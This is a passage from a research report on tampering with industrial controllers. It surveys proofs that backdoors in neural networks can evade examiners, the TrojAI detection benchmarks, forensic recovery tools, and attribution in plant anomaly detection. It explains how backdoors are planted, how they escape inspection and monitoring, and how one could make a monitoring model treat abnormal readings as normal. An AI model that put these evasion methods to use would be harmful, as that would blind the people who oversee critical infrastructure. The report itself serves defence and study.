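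All of these cases are known because somebody noticed a problem. The counts have risen as more people looked, from seven states in the FBI's notice to at least 12 in Cybersecurity Dive's August report. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* gives a federal count of more than 100 systems. Cyberwarrior76 argues that such numbers measure detection rather than the size of the campaign, and that confirmed victims are a sample of the utilities that monitor their equipment. The United States has about 150,000 public water systems, most of them small, and the smallest are the least likely to have anyone monitoring their equipment.

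This skews the record towards lock-outs, which operators can hardly miss, whereas an overridden limit may do nothing visible for years. Suppose attackers reach 100 controllers, lock the operators out of 80 and quietly alter the logic in the other 20. If operators notice every lock-out but only two of the altered programs, the public record will contain 82 cases, and altered logic will make up about 2% of them instead of its true share of 20%. If engineers found both altered programs by reading them, reading will seem to work every time, even though it missed 18 of the 20.

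One organisation noticed changes to its ladder logic, which shows that reading a program can reveal tampering, but how often it does is unknown. Supporters of a mandate can fairly say that undetected changes are a reason to read more programs. Sceptics can reply that the PLCs attacked in these campaigns already ran rule-based logic, and that a mandate would not have made their owners disconnect them from the internet, keep clean backups or look at the programs. There was no known tampering with a neural controller in these incidents, but this doesn't show that such controllers are safer, because few plants use them and an altered one might be harder to recognise.

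A better estimate of how common tampering is would require checking controllers that nobody suspects. An agency could choose a few hundred PLCs at random, copy their programs through a trusted connection and have engineers compare them with the best available records. The agencies have asked operators across the country to review their programs, which could produce similar information. But they ask organisations to report suspicious activity, not how many programs they checked and found clean, and nobody can calculate the rate of tampering without that number.

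## What has been proved about finding backdoors in neural networks

The PLCs in these campaigns ran programs that an engineer could at least open and read. If the controller is a neural network, the engineer needs a tool that finds hidden behaviour in the weights. Computer scientists have proved, under certain assumptions, that some backdoors will evade any such tool. The theorems' relevance to a waterworks depends on what each assumes about who hides the backdoor, what the examiner can see and what kind of network it is.

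### Two meanings of undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the standard definitions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company delivers a model that does well in the bank's tests, but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can work out a slight change to any application that will make the model approve it.

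An examiner receives a model and has to decide whether it came from honest or dishonest training. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient examiner, the size of this difference is negligible:

P(examiner flags a backdoored model) − P(examiner flags an honest model)

An examiner is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a measure of problem size similar to key length in encryption. The difference is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below each of 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on.

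A backdoor is black-box undetectable if examiners cannot detect it by querying the model, which means choosing inputs and observing outputs. It is white-box undetectable if they cannot detect it even when they can see the complete model, including every weight.

In both cases the examiner knows what honest training typically produces but has no trusted copy of the model to compare it with. The theorems therefore matter mainly for tampering that happens before the operator accepts the model, when the operator has no such copy either.

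### Querying the model and seeing its weights

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can take a model from any training procedure and add a black-box undetectable backdoor, meaning one that examiners can't detect if they can only query the model. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. Without the trainer's secret key, an examiner could not find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Acceptance tests alone therefore can't rule out a backdoor, unless the model is small enough for the operator to test every input.

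Goldwasser and colleagues accept that someone who inspects the weights of a model with this kind of backdoor may be able to tell that it has one, but finding an input that triggers it would still be infeasible without the key. An investigator might therefore establish that someone had tampered with a network and never learn when it misbehaves. In ladder logic, an engineer who finds an added rung can usually also read the condition that activates it.

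The 2022 paper proves white-box undetectability for only two kinds of network. Both have a single hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. In one kind, the hidden units compute cosines. The proof for these networks assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. In the other kind, the hidden units replace negative results with zero, as in the tank network, and the proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern planted in random data. Even with the weights and the training data, the examiner can do no better than guess. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept because engineers normally train all of a network's layers.

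Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended white-box undetectability to deep networks from any training procedure. Their result needs a much stronger assumption and an unusual kind of model, one that has been obfuscated, or rewritten so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. The proof assumes a particularly strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation. Under this form, if two programs of the same size always behave identically, nobody can efficiently work out which of them an obfuscated version came from. Cryptographers have designed such methods from well-studied assumptions, but they are still far too slow for practical use.

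The theorem also depends on honest suppliers obfuscating their networks before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets or training data. A backdoored network then looks like the others because all of them are scrambled. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as "purely theoretical". An operator could avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated networks. This is a much weaker demand than legibility, since ordinary networks would still be acceptable.

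### Disarming a backdoor without finding it

Because detection may fail, Goldwasser and colleagues also looked at defences that don't depend on it. A customer could require the trainer to prove cryptographically that it carried out the agreed training. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data, and producing it takes considerably more work than the training alone. This approach suits a trainer who provides only computing power. A maker of industrial controllers also provides expertise, which they consider a much harder case.

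"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a black-box undetectable backdoor can survive any amount of ordinary further training, so defenders can't rely on training the delivered model a little further to break the backdoor.

Smoothing works better, but it protects only against small changes to the input. A smoothed model averages its answers over many slightly altered versions of the input, so a small change can no longer affect the output much. The guarantee that the smoothed model stays accurate holds only if the right answer varies gradually with the input, and the right answer for the tank's pump jumps from run to stop at a level of 90%. If the averaging covered two percentage points on either side, a quarter of the answers at a level of 89% would already be "stop".

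### Examiners with unlimited computing power

The earlier results all assume that the examiner has limited computing time. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) removes that assumption for one class of deep networks. Its backdoors are statistically undetectable, meaning that even an examiner with every weight and unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than guessing whether a network has a backdoor.

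They measure "slightly" by total variation distance, which is the largest difference any test could achieve between the share of backdoored models it flags and the share of honest models it flags. The distance is 0 if the two kinds of model are statistically identical and 1 if some test can separate them perfectly.

Suppose the distance is 0.1, and the examiner receives a model that is equally likely to be honest or backdoored. The best possible test might flag 40% of backdoored models and 30% of honest ones. It is then right about 40% of the backdoored models and 70% of the honest ones, so overall it is right with probability

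½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.70 = 0.55

The best possible examiner is right with probability ½ + ½ × distance. At a distance of 0.1, the examiner is right at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A flag would be even less informative to an operator, because backdoored models are presumably rare. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a flag from this test raises the probability that a model has one from 0.1% to about 0.13%.

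The theorem applies to networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer has random weights that training never changes, and it compresses the input from n numbers to a much smaller number, m.
- In the later layers taken together, a small change going in can't produce a very large change coming out, and a large change can't produce a very small one.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

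For these networks, the distance shrinks roughly in proportion to √(m/n) as the networks grow. When 10,000 inputs are compressed to 100, √(m/n) is 0.1, though the true distance also depends on factors the formula omits. Bogdanov and colleagues also showed that a quick test can achieve an advantage of about this order. The examiner's advantage is therefore small but not negligible, which makes their guarantee weaker than the 2022 one in this respect.

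The formula is not very informative for small networks. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the first layer compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so √(m/n) was about 0.57. If that were the actual distance, the best examiner would be right 79% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues left the exact distance for networks of particular sizes to future work.

The owner of this backdoor can also take any input and produce a clearly different one that the network treats as almost the same. In a plant, a monitoring model with this backdoor could be made to treat abnormal readings as normal. Networks of this class without a backdoor also contain such pairs of inputs, so finding one by brute force doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor. The proof needs cryptographic assumptions only to show that nobody without the secret can find such a pair in a reasonable time.

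The 2022 paper did not establish that kind of advantage for its white-box backdoors. The trainer could hide the backdoor in the cosine networks, but Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the key can efficiently do better than the trainer who has it.

### Detectors that know something about the attacker

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) asked in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* whether a single detector could work against every attacker. Their attacker replaces part of the training data, and training then follows a standard method. Such an attacker could be an outsider who gained access to a supplier's data but controlled nothing else.

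It has been proved that if the data can take infinitely many values, then for any detector there is some combination of clean data and backdoor against which it does no better than guessing. This is true even if the detector has the training data and knows exactly how clean data is distributed.

Universal detection can work if the number of possible values is finite, but it often needs an impractical amount of training data. Pichler and colleagues calculated a lower bound on the number of training examples needed for a detector that is wrong at most 10% of the time. The bound is 10⁹⁴² for a standard set of images of handwritten digits, but only about 10 for a small table of flower measurements.

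A simple controller is more like the table of flowers. Suppose each of the tank's training records gives the level as one of 10 values, the outflow as one of 5, and the command as run or stop, so that 100 different records are possible. Suppose also that the attacker replaces 10% of the records with ones that have almost nothing in common with clean records. A second theorem by Pichler and colleagues then guarantees that a detector with at most 10% error exists once there are about 3.8 million training records. A simulator could produce that many. But the detector needs the training data, which a supplier may not hand over, and with 20 sensors instead of two, the number of possible records becomes enormous.

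Detection is easier when defenders know something about the attacker. If they know what both clean and poisoned data look like, they can use a standard statistical test whose error depends only on how much the two differ. Pichler and colleagues conclude that detectors have to make assumptions about the attacker or the data, and note that their theorem doesn't contradict reported successes against particular attacks. Investigators therefore have an advantage over people who screen models before use. Responders who have recovered an intruder's tools, as they did at Petro Rabigh, can look for what those tools do and don't need a detector that works against every attacker.

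### Decision trees and circuits

None of these theorems compares one form of controller with another. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues come closer in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), where they ask for which kinds of function a defender can detect a backdoor. Their defender sees the whole function and one particular input, and must decide whether that input triggers a backdoor. The Alignment Research Center, where they did the work, calls this dynamic detection in its summary, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. Static detection means judging the model without any particular input.

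They define the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function and the distribution from which inputs come.
2. The trigger is a random input from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function of the same kind. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but may differ from the original on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

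The random trigger is an important restriction on the attacker, because the defender could in general do no better than chance if attackers could choose their own trigger. A real attacker would probably want to choose, so the positive results below are more optimistic than the negative one.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions of that kind can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of weights, according to ARC. The tank network has 65 weights, so the altered function would have to differ on far fewer than one input in 65. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch because a function with a very rare exception is unusual. The defender can repeatedly learn a more normal function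 from samples of the suspect function's behaviour, then check whether most of the learned copies disagree with it on the suspect input.

That method can take far too long, so Christiano and colleagues also studied efficient defenders. What these defenders can do depends on the kind of function.

The defender wins easily when the model is a decision tree. The theorem covers trees whose number of leaves, or end points, is at most a fixed power of the number of inputs. It assumes that every combination of inputs is equally likely but needs no cryptographic assumption. The defender only has to count how many tests the tree applies to the suspect input, which takes about as long as running the tree once.

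To see why this works, consider trees with at most 100 leaves and 40 yes-or-no inputs. Each test halves the share of inputs that continue along a path, so a leaf that comes after k tests receives one input in 2ᵏ. With only 100 leaves, fewer than one random input in 10,000 goes through 20 tests or more. Now suppose the attacker changes the answer for just one random combination of the 40 inputs, the trigger. The trigger's paths in the original and altered trees must have at least 40 tests between them, or the trees would differ on other combinations too. Its path in the original tree almost certainly has fewer than 20 tests, so its path in the altered tree has more than 20. A defender who flags every input that goes through 20 tests or more will be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

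Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than a coin toss at detecting backdoors in general Boolean circuits, even when given the input that triggers the backdoor. They assume that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Boolean circuits combine "and", "or" and "not" operations, and the theorem covers circuits whose size is at most a fixed power of the number of inputs. ARC describes Boolean circuits as essentially as expressive as neural networks, so the theorem suggests that backdoors may also be hard to detect in neural networks in general.

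Ladder logic is made of "and", "or" and "not", so a large ladder program can be a Boolean circuit. If its author has obfuscated it, the negative result applies to it as much as to a network. Writing a controller as readable rules therefore doesn't guarantee that it is safe, which is another reason for a mandate to test whether engineers can predict what a program does, instead of only requiring rules.

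The defence for decision trees also works when people can't read the tree. Software can count the tests on a path without anyone understanding the tree, even if it has 10,000 leaves, which no engineer could take in during an incident. The theorem therefore supports requiring a form of controller that software can analyse, which may be cheaper for suppliers than one that people can read.

Many ladder programs may fall between the two results. In a Boolean formula, each intermediate value feeds only one later operation, much as in a single rung. Christiano and colleagues left open whether an efficient defender can win for formulas.

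The result also assumes that all combinations of readings are equally likely, but a tank spends most of its time at ordinary levels. An honest tree might use many tests for a common situation that needs fine distinctions, and a defender who counted tests would then raise false alarms. The authors suspect that similar methods may work for other input distributions, but they haven't proved it.

### How far the theorems reach into a plant

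None of the five works concerns an industrial controller. They assume a model processes each input separately, whereas a controller's commands affect its next readings. Most also assume the attacker can supply any input, but a controller's inputs come from sensors on physical equipment.

The negative results mostly don't apply to very small networks. The table below shows why the theorems don't guarantee that a backdoor in the tank network, which has two inputs and 16 hidden units, would go undetected.

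| Negative result | What the examiner has | Why it does not cover the tank network |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Answers to queries | If each reading has 1,000 steps, there are only a million inputs, and an examiner can try them all |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Every weight and the training data | Training changes the hidden weights, and two inputs are too few |
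| Kalavasis and colleagues | Every weight | The supplier did not obfuscate the network |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Every weight and unlimited computing power | The first layer expands two inputs to 16 numbers instead of compressing them |
| Christiano and colleagues, circuits | The whole function and the suspect input | An engineer can list every region in which the network follows a single formula |

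This is less reassuring for larger controllers. A controller with 20 inputs, each with 1,000 possible values, has 10⁶⁰ input combinations, too many to test. The white-box result for deep networks would still often not apply, because its second constraint rules out compression in the later layers, and a network that turns many readings into one or two commands usually compresses them gradually. For that reason, Bogdanov and colleagues ran their demonstration on a network that produces a long list of numbers for each picture instead of sorting the pictures into ten categories.

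The attacker in these theorems also usually trains the network, whereas the intruders in the known attacks on PLCs altered controllers already in service. An integrity check could expose such a change to a neural controller, however well the intruder had hidden the backdoor. The theorems are much more relevant to attacks by a dishonest supplier, or by an intruder inside a supplier's systems.

Investigators may have much more evidence than the model alone, including inputs recorded during the incident, access logs and the supplier's training records. The training records could matter a good deal. Christiano and colleagues point out that, in the circuits that defeat every efficient defender, someone who had the secret used to build them could easily detect the trigger. More generally, ARC suggests that information about how a model was trained may make detection feasible where the model alone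 is not enough.

An operator could ask for this information in the purchase contract. If it also had the simulator and the training program, it could repeat the training with its own random numbers and install the result in place of the supplier's weights. Retraining a network with 65 weights would take very little computing, but the operator would still have to trust the simulator and the program.

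## How well backdoor detection and forensic tools work in tests

The theorems show that some backdoors can evade detection, but they don't measure how well tools work against the backdoors researchers have built so far. In tests, tools often find these backdoors when defenders can train them on similar models or know roughly what kind of trigger to look for. They do much worse when the task or the attack is unfamiliar. Even a good tool is of limited use for routine screening, because nearly all of its alarms will be false if nearly all the models are clean.

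### The TrojAI programme

Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a research programme that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity started in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe its methods in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. NIST and other testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor, and grouped them into rounds by task. In each round they published some of the models, labelled as clean or backdoored, so that research teams could build detectors, and kept the rest hidden on NIST's computers. The teams submitted software that estimated the probability that each hidden model had a backdoor. The programme assumed that a customer who received a finished model could examine its weights but could not control how the supplier trained it.

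The main measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ROC-AUC doesn't measure how many clean models a detector would wrongly flag, because that depends on the alarm threshold the user sets.

The teams settled on two main methods, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models, provided there is a reference set of similar models to compare against. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that would set off a backdoor. It takes far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models. Industrial controllers are small, so weight analysis looks promising for them, but someone would have to train the reference set of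 clean and backdoored controllers.

Detection success varied considerably by task. In a 2024 round on malware classifiers, the testers had to lower their usual performance threshold to find any detectors worth analysing, and those averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.72. In a round on instruction-following large language models, every detector scored below 0.6. Detectors also transferred poorly. One team did well on the image models from February 2021 but not on those from two earlier rounds, although the task was the same.

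The testers also tried some detectors on backdoors that worked less reliably than those in the official rounds. The detectors did almost as well on models that answer questions, where the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. For a group of large language models, the four best detectors ranked the official test models perfectly, but the worst of the four did little better than guessing on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. An attacker who can try many times may accept a backdoor that works only some of the time.

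False alarms were a problem throughout. Clean models sometimes learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that detectors can flag as backdoors. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. An operator might still want to know about such a flaw in a pump controller, since it needs fixing whatever its cause, but the alarm could badly mislead an investigator trying to establish whether someone tampered with the controller.

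Backdoors were much easier to detect when they had been added to an existing model and the detector could compare the result with the original. The testers trained most of their smaller models from scratch, partly to avoid making the problem too easy. Operators who keep a known-good copy of a neural controller can therefore use it both to check whether the weights have changed and to give a detector a specific change to examine.

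Removing a backdoor without harming the model remains an unsolved problem. In one test on image classifiers, the best of three methods needed 300 reference images and still let the trigger work about 7% of the time. An operator with a trusted older copy of the model would do better to reload that copy.

### Backdoors in agents that act

The systems in these tests most like controllers are agents trained by reinforcement learning, which choose actions and learn from rewards. As with a pump controller, an agent's actions affect its next readings. TrojAI included four rounds of such agents, and the testers analysed three of those rounds in detail. In all three, a trigger made the agent do the opposite of its task, such as heading for the hazard instead of the goal. The triggers were patterns the agent could meet in its surroundings, which is more realistic for a plant than a signal inserted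 between the sensor and the network.

| Round | The agent's task | Hidden test models | Detectors counted | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | Cross a grid without entering lava | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
| Colorful Memory, September 2024 | Remember an object and find its match | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
| Safety Gymnasium, October 2024 | Drive a simulated vehicle to a target and avoid an obstacle | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |

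These averages include only detectors that had passed a performance threshold, so they show how well good detectors perform, not what a buyer should expect from any given one. The detectors also had between 48 and 222 labelled models from the same round to learn from, while an operator who buys one controller has no comparable set.

Even with a ROC-AUC of 0.95, the selected detectors misjudged roughly one agent in ten. The testers broke down the share of correct verdicts by model properties, and their figures work out to about 87% for the memory task and 90% for the driving task. In the driving task, the detectors correctly judged 95% of the shallower networks but only 84% of the deeper ones. They also did worse on the agents that drove best, which are the ones customers would want to buy.

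Some newer research monitors agents while they run instead of inspecting them once they are finished. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) tests a defence of this kind for single agents and for groups that cooperate or compete. *TMT* (2026) does something similar for robots that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Its detector produces a score each time the robot's model selects an action, including on tasks it has not seen before.

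*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) searches for sequences of moves by another agent that make the suspect agent perform badly, using as few simulated runs as possible, and then adjusts the suspect's behaviour to avoid them. Because it defines a trigger by its effect, it doesn't need a description of the attacker's trigger, but it also can't distinguish a planted backdoor from an unintended weakness.

BehaviorGuard and TMT use detectors from 2019 as baselines. One of BehaviorGuard's baselines is Neural Cleanse, which was built for image classifiers. For each answer the classifier can give, Neural Cleanse computes the smallest change to the input that would force that answer. If one answer needs a much smaller change than the others, it is flagged as the target of a backdoor. This method suits a classifier with a fixed list of answers better than an agent whose actions only make sense in sequence.

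### Detection with little data

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer whose position is closer to that of a waterworks. The developer must decide whether to trust a supplier's model before it enters service. They have one copy of the model, which they can run but not look inside, a few clean inputs, and a general description of the kinds of trigger an attacker might use.

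DeBackdoor starts with a random candidate trigger of one of these kinds and measures how often it switches the model's answer to the one an attacker might want. It then alters the candidate slightly and measures again. It keeps changes that improve the result and, early in the search, some that worsen it, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre candidate. If it ends with a trigger that works almost every time, it flags the model.

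Popovic and colleagues tested DeBackdoor on about 5,400 image classifiers, some from a public competition and some that they trained themselves. For each combination of attack and image set in the competition data, they measured performance on 125 clean and 62 backdoored models. DeBackdoor beat Neural Cleanse and all 39 competition entries, including some that had far more information. It ranked the models perfectly in every combination except one, which used handwritten digits. Its ROC-AUC fell to 0.9 there because some triggers were large enough to redraw the digit and would have fooled a clean model too.

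Even when a detector scores every backdoored model above every clean one, the user must still choose a threshold in advance. On the hardest set of images, DeBackdoor's best triggers for one kind of attack scored an average of 59% against backdoored models and 10% against clean ones, with no overlap between the two groups. But with the 95% threshold that Popovic and colleagues used for another attack, DeBackdoor would have missed more than a third of the backdoored models. A developer with only one model who didn't know which attack to expect would not have known to set the threshold lower.

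All of these models classified single images. A controller's trigger might be a sequence of readings, and DeBackdoor can search only for kinds of trigger that someone has specified. Still, the result shows that a customer can detect some backdoors without the weights or the training data.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a detector catches 95% of altered models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. A regulator uses it to screen 100,000 controllers, and 1 in 1,000 of them is altered. The detector flags 95 of the 100 altered controllers. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. The share of its alarms that are right is

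95 ÷ (95 + 4,995) ≈ 2%

Now suppose that investigators use the same detector on 1,000 controllers at plants where they have found traces of intruders, and that 1 in 5 of these controllers is altered. The detector flags 190 of the 200 altered controllers and 40 of the 800 clean ones, so the share is

190 ÷ (190 + 40) ≈ 83%

The detector is equally good in both cases. In the first, it simply has far more clean controllers to be wrong about.

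Such tools are therefore more useful after an incident than for routine screening. In routine screening, the regulator would have to order more than 5,000 investigations to find 95 altered controllers, and operators would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before the end. After an incident, investigators already have other reasons for suspicion and would examine the plants anyway, so a false alarm adds little work, and they can use the detector's results to decide where to start.

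However, a clean result is less reassuring after an incident. Of the 1,000 suspect controllers, 770 pass the test and 10 of those are altered, so a controller that passes still has about a 1.3% chance of being altered. That is much lower than the original 20%, but an operator might want more evidence before restarting a chemical plant.

Better detectors could make screening practical, but it would be hard to show that they were good enough. If 1 controller in 1,000 is altered, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. The driving round of TrojAI had 80 hidden models, of which about 40 were presumably clean, far too few to measure a rate that low. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on DeBackdoor's 125 clean models, its true false alarm rate could still be 2%. It would take about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms to be reasonably confident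 of 0.1%.

Running a second test on every flagged model would help if the two tests made unrelated mistakes. In that case, if both were as accurate as the test in the example, about 27% of the models the regulator flagged twice would have a backdoor. But a clean model with a natural weakness may well set off both tests.

Detectors that monitor a running controller have a similar problem because they run so many checks. A detector that checked a pump controller every second, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per check, would raise about 86 false alarms a day. A practical system would have to combine the results of many checks before alerting anyone.

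### Tools for use after an incident

Investigators have fewer tools than the amount of detection research might suggest. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls the methods for investigating AI systems immature relative to the stakes. It maps each stage of an investigation against how much access investigators have to the system, and treats the combinations that have no methods as open problems. It also proposes collecting evidence in order of how quickly each kind disappears.

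*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated that the result of an investigation can depend entirely on access to the device. If a model keeps learning in service, its stored copy no longer matches the one that misbehaved, so investigators need the version in the device. The paper's tool takes a snapshot of the device's main memory and of the memory on its graphics processor, where the weights often are. It finds the model's structure, uses that to locate each layer's weights, and rebuilds a working copy on the investigator's computer. It recovered all 30 test models exactly, the largest with about 94 million parameters.

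They separately simulated a self-driving car that misreads a traffic sign after learning from data that an attacker has slowly poisoned. They produced 24 poisoned models and 8 clean ones. Using the recovered weights, Neural Cleanse found the attacker's target in all 24 poisoned models and flagged none of the clean ones, although in four of the poisoned models it also identified a second class of sign that the attacker had not targeted. A detector that could only query the models found no backdoors and took between 41 and 58 hours per model. Neural Cleanse took about an hour and a half, plus up to six hours to recover the model.

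The eight clean models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate well. A tool that wrongly flags 30% of clean models would have about a 6% chance of passing all eight. Neural Cleanse did badly on the competition models that Popovic and colleagues used, so its perfect score here is probably due partly to the kinds of backdoor in the simulation.

AI Psychiatry relies on the device running common neural network software, such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, which a small industrial controller may not use. The model must also still be in the device's memory, and removing a controller's processors, as engineers did at Petro Rabigh, could erase it. Plants with models that learn in service would need to tell staff to copy the memory before switching anything off.

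The weights alone may not be enough to run a recovered model. In *Achieving Zen*, Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues point out that earlier recovery tools ignored the model's program code, which an investigator needs to reuse the model or analyse its internals. Their successor tool aims to recover this code too and to identify which public model a customised one came from. If it can do so reliably, an investigator without a known-good copy might at least obtain the public model the supplier started from.

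*BEAGLE* (2023) starts with a few backdoored models and inputs captured from attacks. It separates each input into a clean version and the trigger that sets off the backdoor, groups similar attacks, and uses what it learns about each group to improve the scanners that check other models. The evaluation covered 10 known attacks and 2,532 models, and compared BEAGLE with nine other methods. The approach could help a supplier whose customers all use similar controllers, because evidence from the first plant attacked could protect the rest. But somebody has to notice the first attack and save the inputs, which a plant that doesn't log its sensor readings couldn't do.

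Other tools look for the source of the poison. Poison Forensics, published in 2022, works back from an input the model got wrong to the training examples responsible. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) explains that the tool repeatedly groups the training data and discards the groups that don't contribute to the error. The remaining examples should be the poisoned ones. An investigator could then ask who supplied them and when, which can't be determined from the model's weights.

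The same 2024 paper found that Poison Forensics and another tracing method did less well when the training data was unbalanced. Plant data is usually very unbalanced, with months of normal operation for every hour of unusual operation. The paper's own tool, FLForensics, traces an attack to a participant instead of to individual examples. It is for federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. *UTrace* (2024) also deals with poisoning in private collaborative training. These tools would suit a group of utilities that trained a controller together. To trace poisoning in a controller it had bought, a single utility would need the supplier to keep the training data and hand it over.

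### Whether explanations point to the right sensor

Some plants use a learned model to detect attacks rather than to control equipment. The model predicts the next readings and raises an alarm if the real ones differ too much. Because the alarm covers the whole plant, researchers add attribution methods to help the operator decide where to look. These methods score each sensor and actuator by how much it contributed to the alarm.

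Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested whether attribution scores point to the component the attacker manipulated. Earlier studies had encouraging results but covered few attacks. One located eight of ten attacks on a water treatment testbed, though the dataset contained 32, and another examined only two. Fung and colleagues combined five anomaly detectors with eight attribution methods and assessed 156 manipulations. These came from real attacks on water treatment and distribution systems in Singapore and from a simulated chemical process.

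The methods did worse than the earlier studies suggested. Picking the component with the largest prediction error, as those studies had proposed, performed poorly. More sophisticated methods did better, but only if they analysed the moment when the manipulation began. Detectors often raised the alarm either immediately or much later, and explanations computed at those points were inaccurate. One reason is that in a connected plant, falsifying a tank's level soon makes the pumps and flows abnormal too, so the original fault is harder to pick out.

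Combining several methods worked better than any one of them. Fung and colleagues also see potential for attribution outside real-time work. This again favours investigators over operators, because an investigator can go back through the records, estimate when the trouble began and run the analysis at that point, while an operator has to use the explanation that comes with the alarm.

Later work has mostly tried to account for the connections between components. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) argues that SHAP and similar methods are impractical for large water systems because they score components one at a time. It proposes a method that scores combinations of sensors and actuators. *ShaTS* (2025) adapts SHAP to data that changes over time. In three of its example attacks, two on valves and one on a pump, ShaTS and SHAP both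 ranked the attacked pump first, but neither ranked the manipulated valves in its top three. ShaTS identified the right section of the plant in all three attacks, and SHAP did in two. Knowing the section would narrow an engineer's search, but the engineer would still have to work out which device to examine.

Two papers from 2026 each illustrate their method with a single successful example, which can't show how often the method is right. In *ASTRO* (2026), SHAP correctly highlighted the level sensors that an attacker had targeted, along with the pumps connected to them. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) uses a language model to compare readings with rules for how sensors and actuators normally relate, then explain in words which relation no longer holds. Its example analyses a point about 250 seconds after the attack began, the sort of delay that caused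 problems for the methods Fung and colleagues tested. A rule-based explanation is easier for an engineer to check against the plant than a list of scores.

All these studies test whether a method can identify the false reading or command, not whether it can detect that someone has altered the controller. The two tasks overlap when a tampered controller sends a wrong command, because the model used to monitor the plant would then classify that command as abnormal. Fung and colleagues found that the hardest manipulations to locate were small ones and those affecting actuators with a few fixed states. An on/off pump is one such actuator, so an altered pump controller may be among the harder cases for these methods.

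## Rule-based and neural controllers compared after an incident

Suppose the tank at the waterworks overflows one night. The data historian recorded the level passing 90% at 02:10 and reaching the rim at 02:16, with the pump running throughout. The float switch that should have cut the pump's power at 95% had jammed. The controller should have stopped the pump well before the water reached the switch, and investigators have to work out why it didn't.

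They first check for causes outside the program. A welded contact in the motor's starter would keep the pump running after a stop command. A level sensor stuck at 80% would make a healthy controller overfill the tank. The records rule out both, because the PLC received readings of 93% and 97% and kept commanding the pump to run. These checks are the same whether the controller is one line of structured text or a network with 65 weights.

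### Getting the program out of the PLC

The investigators now need a copy of what the PLC was running, and getting it is often the hardest step. Failing to get it can be expensive. After the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, the company shut down the whole pipeline because it couldn't tell whether its physical equipment was also under attack. George Mason University's *PLC Forensic Toolset for Industrial Control Systems* cites this case as a reason to develop better tools.

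In 2023 Cook found no standard method for acquiring evidence from PLCs, and no manufacturer that supplied a forensic toolkit for them. Manufacturers use their own file formats, protocols and firmware, so a tool for one make of PLC often fails on another, and a firmware update can make the tool obsolete. A PLC's permanent memory is embedded in the circuitry, so investigators can't remove it and copy it like a hard disk. Some PLCs have a debugging port on the circuit board, but using it takes specialist knowledge and would probably disrupt the plant.

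Many plants can't stop for an investigation. *Tools, Techniques, and Methodologies*, a 2018 survey by Awad, Beztchi and colleagues, describes control systems that often have to run around the clock, so investigators must copy memory while its contents are changing. The copying can also slow the plant's network. A waterworks could run one pump by hand for a day while someone examines its PLC, but a chemical plant may not be able to do this.

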